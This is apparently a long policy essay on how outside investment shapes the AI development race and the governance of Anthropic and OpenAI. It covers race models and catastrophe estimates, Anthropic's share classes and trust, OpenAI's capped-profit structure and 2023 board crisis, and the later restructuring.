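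| Scenario | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, prize of 3B | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize of B | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, prize of 9B | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, early arrival doesn't help | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
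| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing on research, which attributes to the contest whatever the other two forces cannot explain. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed after the shared hazard. If the starting risk is 25% rather than 75%, those figures fall to 69% and 20%.

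The 95% figures also leave the labs no computing to serve customers, since safety research takes the other 5%. Gan's model omits sales revenue from the labs' goals, but a real lab that has to impress investors could hardly ignore it.

Higher valuations do not necessarily mean a bigger prize in this sense. If B and Π both grow tenfold, π and the hurdle stay the same. Multiplying all profits by ten also changes no decision in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but how steeply profits rise with capability does matter. If α went from 2 to 3 in their example and h stayed at 0.9, the lower boundary would rise to 1 and permanent pacing would no longer be stable.

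Stock prices do not show how unequal the outcome will be. OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth about a trillion dollars because investors expect both to prosper, or because they expect one to win everything but can't tell which.

Impatient owners could also speed up the race without any change in the prize. Gan's model uses a discount rate of 3% a year. If a lab's owners wanted 20% a year, as the backers of a venture fund might, the hurdle for three labs would rise to about 12.5% a month, above the 10.6% at which four labs already race as hard as the model allows. This argument depends on who owns the labs, while the argument about the prize applies to any profit-seeking owner.

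### More labs

Gan's result for extra labs assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, the labs may respond by slowing down, but in his calculations the total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. They find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. But new labs usually bring new money rather than taking a share of their rivals' budgets, so Gan's set-up, in which every lab has its own computing, better describes what investors do.

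More entrants look dangerous in nearly every race model, except Armstrong's case in which teams know only their own strength and skill matters a great deal. That case is a poor fit for labs that publish benchmark scores and sell their AI models to each other's staff. All of these race models take the number of labs as given, so they cannot show that more capital produces more labs.

### More computing for each lab

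The models differ most on what happens when existing labs get richer. Jensen and his co-authors study labs that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. They model investment as a lower price for computing. Cloud companies regularly offer such discounts, and the paper's examples include OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft.

Three numbers decide the effect of cheaper computing. α (not the α in Fudenberg and Koh's model) is how quickly safety improves with the computing spent on it, and β is the same for performance. θ is how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance rises. For identical labs, **cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if it is smaller.**

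If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. A lab that doubles its computing and splits it in the same proportions as before then raises its performance by 41%. If it previously had a 20% chance of causing a disaster, that chance rises to 26% when θ is 2 and falls to 17% when θ is 0.5. The claim that rich labs can afford to be safe thus depends on θ, which is hard to estimate. Jensen and colleagues found much less research on how safety grows with computing than on how performance does.

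It also matters whether the money goes to one lab or to several. Funding that gives one lab a modest discount can increase the danger, but a huge discount makes disaster very unlikely, because the other labs cannot keep up and the favoured lab can spend freely on safety. This holds only if the favoured lab is hurrying solely to beat the others, since a lab that wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake would keep hurrying. In 2026 investors gave enormous sums to at least two close rivals, which is less reassuring than a huge discount for one lab.

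In this model, giving the money to the lab that cares most about safety reliably helps only if its rival believes safety is very easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the labs differ instead in how much they fear a disaster, it is often better to fund the one that fears it less. That lab then feels less pressure to skimp on safety, and its more careful rival won't skimp much to keep up. Jensen and his co-authors tested these claims by computer on many sets of numbers but did not prove them. They also assumed that every lab values winning, so the results do not apply to a lab that cares only about safety.

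Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm has enough for both speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, and firms keep racing even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

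### More money for safety

Extra safety work has some benefit in every model that includes it, but labs can use part of that benefit to go faster. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing at every lab lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

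In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, but doesn't guarantee it. If the danger grows steadily with the firms' lead over safety research, racing can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Safety progress in the model comes from outside the firms and protects both equally, which fits published research funded by a charity or government better than it fits the work of a lab's private safety team.

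An investor who wants a lab to spend more on safety faces a practical problem, because the same chips can be used for safety research or to develop new capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) considers a single regulated lab that moves computing from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff. In this scenario, the shift lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. New capital could in principle pay for the same work without taking computing from customers or researchers. But a racing lab, unlike the lab in Gan's scenario, has no regulator to make it spend the money on safety.

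### Would the labs race anyway?

Defenders of investors often say that the labs would race even without them. The models support this limited claim. In Armstrong's model, teams cut their precautions without any funding, and in the Chicago model, firms race because other firms do.

There is also a little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour both appeared to affect how much risk the player took. These findings came from exploratory analysis, though. Every version of the game also had a rival and a reward for getting ahead, so the experiment can't show how much a larger reward or a richer opponent would change the risk players took.

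The objection does much less to show that money makes no difference. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 53% with two labs and 75% with three. A single lab would have the same low hurdle as an industry under a common rule, because it would have no rivals to beat and would bear all of the shared hazard itself. Outside capital accounts for the rise from 53% to 75% if it is the only reason the third lab exists, but it may account for none of it if Amazon or Microsoft would otherwise have built a lab of its own.

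None of the models estimates how many labs would exist without outside capital. They also treat each lab as a single decision-maker, so they cannot show what happens when shareholders want to move faster than managers do. They are even less useful for studying venture firms in particular, because a dollar from Sequoia buys the same computing as a dollar from Amazon.

In two models of the race, one lab's decision to slow down can lead its rivals to slow down too, which counters the argument that refusing the money would be pointless because they would carry on. In Gan's main scenario, if one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only about a quarter of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful and expect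 rivals to slow down whenever one firm can credibly commit to caution.

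## What investors can and cannot order a lab to do

A lab has shareholders, directors, executives and sometimes a nonprofit with power over the board, and they may disagree about how fast the lab should move. Whether investors can hurry the lab, or stop it from slowing down, depends partly on which of these groups can overrule the others.

No shareholder can directly order a company to release a product. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, the board of directors runs the company, mostly through the executives it appoints. Investors must get the board to act, or use a contract to block something it wants to do.

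### An investor's usual powers

Weiss (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, compares the two labs' structures with the economic rights and control rights in a typical startup deal. Economic rights determine how much an investor gets paid, and control rights give the investor some say over the company.

A venture firm that leads a round often chooses a director. The director can argue for an earlier release and vote to dismiss the chief executive, but must by law act for the company and all its shareholders, even when the venture firm wants something else. Shareholders elect other directors and vote on mergers and changes to the charter, the company's founding document. Venture firms also tend to negotiate a veto over a few big steps, such as selling the company, and the right to see regular accounts. As a last resort, shareholders can sue the directors, though courts rarely second-guess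 an honest and informed business decision.

Investors normally have no right to set a product's release date. An investor who wants a model released sooner has to apply pressure in some other way, such as by threatening the chief executive's job.

Anthropic's investors had limited powers of this kind even before it listed. In early October 2026, holders of preferred shares, the type that venture firms usually buy, elected one of its seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). She was Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. If she refused to approve certain issues of new shares, terms protecting earlier investors from dilution took effect. An older version of the charter had given her more power, because Anthropic needed the approval of either Razavi or 61% of the directors for matters listed in a secret agreement. Outsiders can't tell whether any of those matters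 concerned safety.

The special rights attached to preferred shares usually end when a company goes public, because those shares convert to common shares. Venture firms therefore probably had more formal power over Anthropic when it was private than they have now, although critics often treat the stock market as the greater threat.

### What directors of a public benefit corporation owe

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Their directors must balance that purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

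Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest in this balance. A court will accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if some person of sound judgment would approve it. A board can meet that test whether it delays a model or rushes one out, so the law gives cautious directors a defence against angry shareholders but doesn't require caution.

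People whom an unsafe model might harm cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only shareholders can, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need only $2 million of shares if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's first closing price, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, while 2% of the company would have cost roughly $26 billion. The listing therefore let far more people sue, including, in principle, a charity that thinks the company is taking too little care. Even a plaintiff who won would probably not collect damages from the directors, because the law generally protects them from personal liability for an honest failure to strike the right balance.

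### Anthropic's five kinds of share

An ordinary share comes with both a vote and a claim on profits. Anthropic has separated the two, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
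| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, with a single share | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with a single share | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

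Class N shares keep Anthropic's largest suppliers, Amazon and Google, out of ordinary votes. Each held a stake worth over $100 billion at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If either company sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares become Class A shares and gain votes.

The founders decide together how to cast the 50.1% vote. Financial Express reports that each founder who remains in their holding company, the Founder LLC, has one vote in that decision. Four of the seven can therefore win almost any ordinary shareholder vote, even if the other three and all public shareholders oppose them. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. While all seven remain, a choice between two options can deadlock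 only if someone abstains, but deadlock becomes more likely as founders leave.

Each founder also kept about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the listing, which gives each of them 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express. When all seven founders agree, they control about 61% of the vote. New shares cannot dilute the 50.1% block, and a founder could give away 98% of their stock without losing their say over that block.

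Accounts differ on when this control ends. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* puts the end about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three. Both would be right if founders could stay in the LLC for some years after leaving their jobs, though neither article mentions such a rule. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company also gets a staggered board when the founders' share ends. Only some directors on such a board face election each year, so a hostile investor would need several years to replace them all.

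### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees own no Anthropic stock, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Under the trust's original design, they receive advance notice of certain important board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

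NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. The trust's real power is therefore its board majority, which is narrow. In early October one of the trust's four seats was empty, leaving three directors it had chosen and three it had not. Under the charter then in force, Amodei would have broken a tie. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who published a close reading of the S-1, adds that one of the four seats has more complicated rules than the others.

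The trust has no end date, but before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it on terms that Anthropic had not published. loops found no such power in the charter of September 2026 and concluded that the power must be in the trust's agreement, which is still private.

The new share classes gave the founders a larger role. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. The employees' votes come from their Class E shares, which depend almost entirely on how much stock each has pledged to charity. Those shares expire along with the founders' share, and he expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. He also expects the founders to stay in control until well after the date when Anthropic anticipates the singularity, meaning runaway progress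 in AI. If so, **the trust will be at its weakest in the years when its judgment would matter most.**

Anthropic could also stop being a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware's standard rules, the board must propose the change and a majority of shareholder votes must approve it. The founders could supply the votes, but they would still need the support of at least one director chosen by the trust.

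### Who could stop a delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars. Its testers doubt that the model will stay under human control, and the board votes four to three to delay its release by three months. The share price falls, and shareholders demand that Anthropic release the model.

The public shareholders can do very little. They have no vote on releases, the trust fills four of the board seats, and the founders' share outvotes them on the other three. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes. Anyone with $2 million of stock could sue, but would have to show that the directors were badly informed, conflicted or irrational.

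Shareholders would also struggle to argue that Anthropic had misled them. In a draft of its S-1, the company warned of decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests and business performance", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit reports a similar warning that the company could delay or abandon opportunities in order to pursue its public purpose, even if that hurt the share price in the near term.

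The founders have more options. They cannot use the 50.1% vote to replace the four directors who voted for the delay if the trust chose those four, but they could persuade one of them to switch, or try to overrule the trust with the employees' help. The trustees could also end the delay by replacing those directors.

A delay is more likely to start with Amodei, since executives plan most releases. If the other founders and the trust's directors support him, no investor has the formal power to end it. Anthropic's structure strongly protects a delay that its founders want, but gives much less protection to one that the trust's directors impose on unwilling founders.

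At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would have the deciding role. OpenAI Group PBC, which the Foundation partly owns, has run the business since a reorganisation in October 2025, according to an online guide to both labs' governance by jeanne-s. The Foundation started with about 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove all of the Group's directors. Microsoft started with a slightly larger stake and got no such power.

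OpenAI also made safety promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to be satisfied before the reorganisation could go ahead. On safety and security matters, the Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the Group's executives want it.

If OpenAI delayed the same model, its investors could not elect a more impatient board. Because OpenAI is still private, shareholders would need to hold 2% of the company, or about $17 billion of stock at the March 2026 valuation, to sue. They would also have to argue that the delay wasn't about safety, since OpenAI's directors are not allowed to weigh profits in safety decisions. On paper, this protects a delay better than Anthropic's arrangement, because Anthropic's directors must give some weight to shareholders'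 returns.

The weak point is the Foundation itself, whose board could appoint directors who favour a release and presumably has some control over who sits on its own safety committee. When the new structure took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the Group's board, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, who sat only on the Foundation's board and attended the Group's meetings as an observer.

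Outside shareholders are unlikely to be able to make Elon Musk release an xAI model or stop him from releasing one. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, and it now belongs to SpaceX, where Musk has shares with extra votes. No trust or foundation has authority over him.

### Whom these structures protect

Anthropic's supporters can point out that its structure works as intended. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that the founders sought extra votes to help insulate themselves from outside shareholders. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Public shareholders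 have no votes they could use to make him break that promise.

The founders' share also addresses part of an earlier criticism. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law School that public investors would be able to block the company's safety mission. Public investors now can't block it through ordinary votes unless the founders agree with them or can't agree among themselves.

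Investors bought the shares anyway, at a listing price above the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first announced. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because the company is a public benefit corporation. When demand is this strong, a lab can apparently deny investors control and still raise as much as it wants. This weakens the claim that founders must give up control to raise capital, although few companies will ever be in Anthropic's position.

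Critics reply that the structure protects the founders from everyone else as well as from investors. The Los Angeles Times calls their control "designed to be impregnable" and says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which weakens their financial motive for speed but doesn't remove it, because the remaining 20% would be worth about $4.6 billion for each of them at the first closing price.

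Investors often worry about unequal voting rights. *Misalignment Under the Radar* argues that they insulate company insiders from the owners, and lists "golden shares", single shares with special powers much like Class T, among the less obvious ways to do this. The evidence on returns is mixed. The paper cites research finding that companies with both unequal votes and a staggered board did worse than the market. But according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, quoted by Lichtenberg, technology companies that listed with unequal votes since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. Neither finding shows whether such companies do less harm to the public.

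The study of startup fraud described earlier is a better guide to that. It found more fraud where founders controlled the board. By that standard Anthropic looks safer than SpaceX, because its founders don't choose most of the directors. But this is reassuring only if the trust chooses directors who would stand up to the founders over safety.

So far the trust has mostly chosen people with experience running large organisations. In October, the directors it had chosen were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis. The four trustees are the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Anthropic says in the S-1 that the trust should include expertise in AI safety, yet none of the four is known mainly for work in that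 field. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to keep AI under control, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its membership supports his view. Its members may still be good at noticing when executives are fooling themselves. But they would depend on the company's own staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous, and the staff report to the founders.

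The trustees have no financial stake, but the directors they elect can have one. Hastings, one of those directors, has a small holding, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the listing.

Investors can also apply pressure without votes. In 2023 Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff helped reverse its board's decision to fire Altman, even though the board had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same could not happen there, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening.

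Since then Anthropic has given its employees a formal role that OpenAI's staff did not have. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei or blocked a release, angry employees could threaten to leave, but they could also use their Class E votes to help the founders overrule the trust. The employees with the most votes are those who have pledged the most stock to charity, so they should care less about the share price than the staff as a whole. But many of them would also be loyal to the founders, and nothing in the voting rules offsets that.

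## OpenAI's profit caps, the 2023 board crisis and the power to withhold money

OpenAI's early investors had very little formal power. They could not elect its directors, and the company warned them in writing that they might never see a profit. But OpenAI kept needing more money, and each time it asked, investors could refuse or set conditions.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI announced that the first investors in its for-profit arm could receive at most 100 times their money, and that it expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). It negotiated each investor's cap in advance. Any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

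A firm that put $10 million into OpenAI's first round could keep at most $1 billion in profits, as TechCrunch worked out at the time. If its share of the profits came to $900 million, it would keep all of it. If its share came to $3 billion, it would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

In principle, a cap makes investors less keen on gambles like the fast plan in the earlier example, because they gain nothing from a bigger success once they reach the cap. But a cap of 100 times the investment is so high that it would rarely affect anyone's choices.

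In July 2019, shortly before the company invested in OpenAI, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told colleagues that the profit cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to court exhibits that GeekWire reviewed. If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to earn far more by renting it computers than from the capped investment.

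Later caps were lower but still generous. In a January 2023 memo, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on total investments of $13 billion, about seven times the money. A footnote added 20% a year from 2025, according to GeekWire's report from the trial. At that rate, the $92 billion would double in about four years.

OpenAI warned investors in large purple boxes at the start of its paperwork, and all of them agreed that the company's charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes the operating agreement, which advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the for-profit arm, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

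### Revenue before AGI

In 2019 OpenAI planned to focus on research rather than commercial products. It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe artificial general intelligence.

That plan lasted about a year. OpenAI (2024) later explained that by 2020, to raise more capital, it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI arrived. "So we built our first product," the company wrote. By its own account, the need for investment changed what it did, and nobody had to order the change.

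Microsoft was the investor OpenAI most needed to please. During negotiations over further funding in February 2021, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The next month, the two companies agreed on an investment of up to $2 billion.

Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people inside the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wanted OpenAI to hit that target to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales operation and its business with large companies.

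This is the clearest known case of an investor using its unpaid investment to change a frontier lab's priorities. The evidence is second-hand, because Murati was reporting what Altman said Microsoft had said, and a chief executive might well blame an investor for a target he wanted anyway. The target was also for sales, so OpenAI could have met it by selling its existing models, without building new ones faster or testing them less.

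Microsoft sometimes asked for things OpenAI was already doing. In January 2023 Nadella asked when ChatGPT would have a paid version, and Altman said he hoped to have it ready by the end of the month. Altman asked whether Nadella had a preference, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. The subscription went on sale on 1 February.

Microsoft's first investment did give it one formal power, the right to approve what the contract called "Major Decisions", including mergers, payouts and changes to OpenAI's structure. Those decisions needed the consent of investors who had supplied most of the capital, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of it. The list in GeekWire's account does not include the choice of chief executive, so the veto was little use to Microsoft when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

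### Five days in November 2023

In the autumn of 2023 Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of OpenAI employees' shares, which were strictly rights to a share of profits. The press put the company's valuation at about $86 billion, roughly three times its level earlier that year. The sale would have made many employees rich, but it had not closed.

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a member of the nonprofit's board, had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. At other directors' request, he wrote a report in which, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that was bad for developing safe AGI. Another director, Helen Toner, later testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch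 from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the board told Murati, by then chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day.

At noon on Friday, Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati had warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. The board also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as a director, and he resigned from the company within hours. The head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and several other researchers quit the same day.

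Nadella texted Altman early on Saturday that he had "one idea". By the evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion.

Several other investors were meanwhile central to the campaign for Altman's return, according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future*. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, posted that he wanted Altman back "but will back him in whatever he does next". He was in effect offering to fund a rival if the board did not reinstate him.

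On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

By Monday most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed too. Nadella said "surprises are bad" and called for changes in how OpenAI was governed (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*).

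On Tuesday Altman discussed possible new directors with Nadella, Scott and Smith by text. He proposed a board of Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who would stay. He asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" OpenAI announced his return that night.

### Why the board gave way

Microsoft's job offer gave the staff revolt much of its force. An employee who resigns alone loses a salary and unvested shares and probably changes nothing. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone meant the staff could leave together for a company that already had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology, leaving the directors in charge of a company with no staff. Kahn's *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (2023), published on the Sunday morning, had already concluded that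 Nadella had the decisive advantage.

Microsoft also had money to withhold. Press reports that weekend said it had delivered only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of it as cloud computing credits. But GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and described no threat to stop paying. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his case, so they would have had good reason to include evidence of such a threat. Nadella could still have made one by phone, or the directors could have guessed that the funding was at risk without being told.

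Nadella explained the offer as a defensive move. He testified that hiring the whole team was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. Courthouse News reports that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. His explanation is believable, but the offer put the same pressure on the board whatever his motive.

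The order of events fits less well with the idea that investors organised the whole thing. Brockman, Pachocki and the other researchers quit on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job.

Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion is an average of over $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, though senior staff presumably held much more than the rest. Thrive had not yet paid for the shares it planned to buy, and the press reported that the sale was in doubt. It went ahead after Altman returned.

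The staff had reason to sign the letter out of both money and loyalty, so we can't tell from the signatures which mattered more. The people who resigned on Friday risked their shares with nothing else arranged, which looks more like loyalty. But even they could have been fairly confident that some investor would fund whatever Altman did next.

The directors' own mistakes helped the investors and the staff. The board gave Murati less than a day to prepare and never published Sutskever's report, so employees had to judge the dismissal from one vague phrase about candour. Nadella said he could not get specifics either, and called the affair "amateur city". McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

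Sutskever's testimony is the best evidence of what changed a director's mind. He said he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called the reversal "a Hail Mary". He may not be wholly independent, because he said in an earlier deposition that he assumed OpenAI was paying his lawyers, as a commentary posted with the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* points out.

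The most likely explanation is that the staff's threat to leave forced the board to reverse itself, and that Microsoft's money made the threat believable. Investors could not have forced the reversal without the employees. The employees might have succeeded without Microsoft, but some of them would surely have hesitated.

*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, calls this a "superstakeholder" problem. AI startups depend unusually heavily on scarce talent and big technology companies, so rules that restrain only ordinary shareholders miss some of those with the most influence. Altman said something similar on a podcast quoted by California Insider. He said the board had the legal power to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that a governance failure of its own.

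Microsoft's influence is easier to see in the choice of the new directors. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had sat on Amazon's board. He testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Scott also gave Greene a "strong strong no", according to GeekWire. Neither candidate joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, later did.

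Microsoft, an investor with no seat on the board, was vetting prospective directors who were supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors, and it got a non-voting observer on the new board. It did not get everything it wanted. Smith thought Summers was "too risky", but Summers joined anyway. Nadella testified that OpenAI could have ignored all his suggestions, and Taylor pointed out that the outgoing board formally appointed the new one.

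### Funding that depended on a new structure

Investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not reorganise its for-profit arm within two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming reports, OpenAI details plans to turn into a for-profit company* (2024). OpenAI also asked these investors not to fund certain rivals.

In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round with a tighter deadline. It disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Together with the earlier terms, this put up to $26.6 billion at risk, about twice OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

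OpenAI gave its reasons in December 2024. In 2019 it had thought that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but major companies were now investing hundreds of billions, and OpenAI had to raise more than it had imagined. It wrote that investors wanted to help but that at this scale they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would pay for the mission, though the structure had been designed in 2019 to prevent exactly that.

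Fortune (2024) suggested that some investors may already have turned OpenAI down because of the caps. Venture funds also eventually need to sell their stakes, and ordinary shares are much easier to sell on a stock exchange than an individually negotiated right to a limited share of profits.

OpenAI's leaders seem to have wanted much the same change as the investors did, so none of this proves that investors forced it on them. Reports that OpenAI planned to spin off its for-profit arm had been circulating since August 2024, before the October round closed. The investors' terms added a deadline and a large penalty for changing course. The terms could also have helped management, which could tell regulators that billions of dollars depended on their approval.

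### The campaign to keep the nonprofit in control

Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would give up control of OpenAI and become a shareholder that funded work in health care, education and science.

Two state attorneys general could obstruct OpenAI's recapitalization. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in that state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to study the deal.

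Opponents focused on persuading these two offices. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. A separate campaign, Not For Private Gain, argued in *An Open Letter* that OpenAI had a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interests ahead of investors'. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) dismissed the April petition as full of "serious misconceptions".

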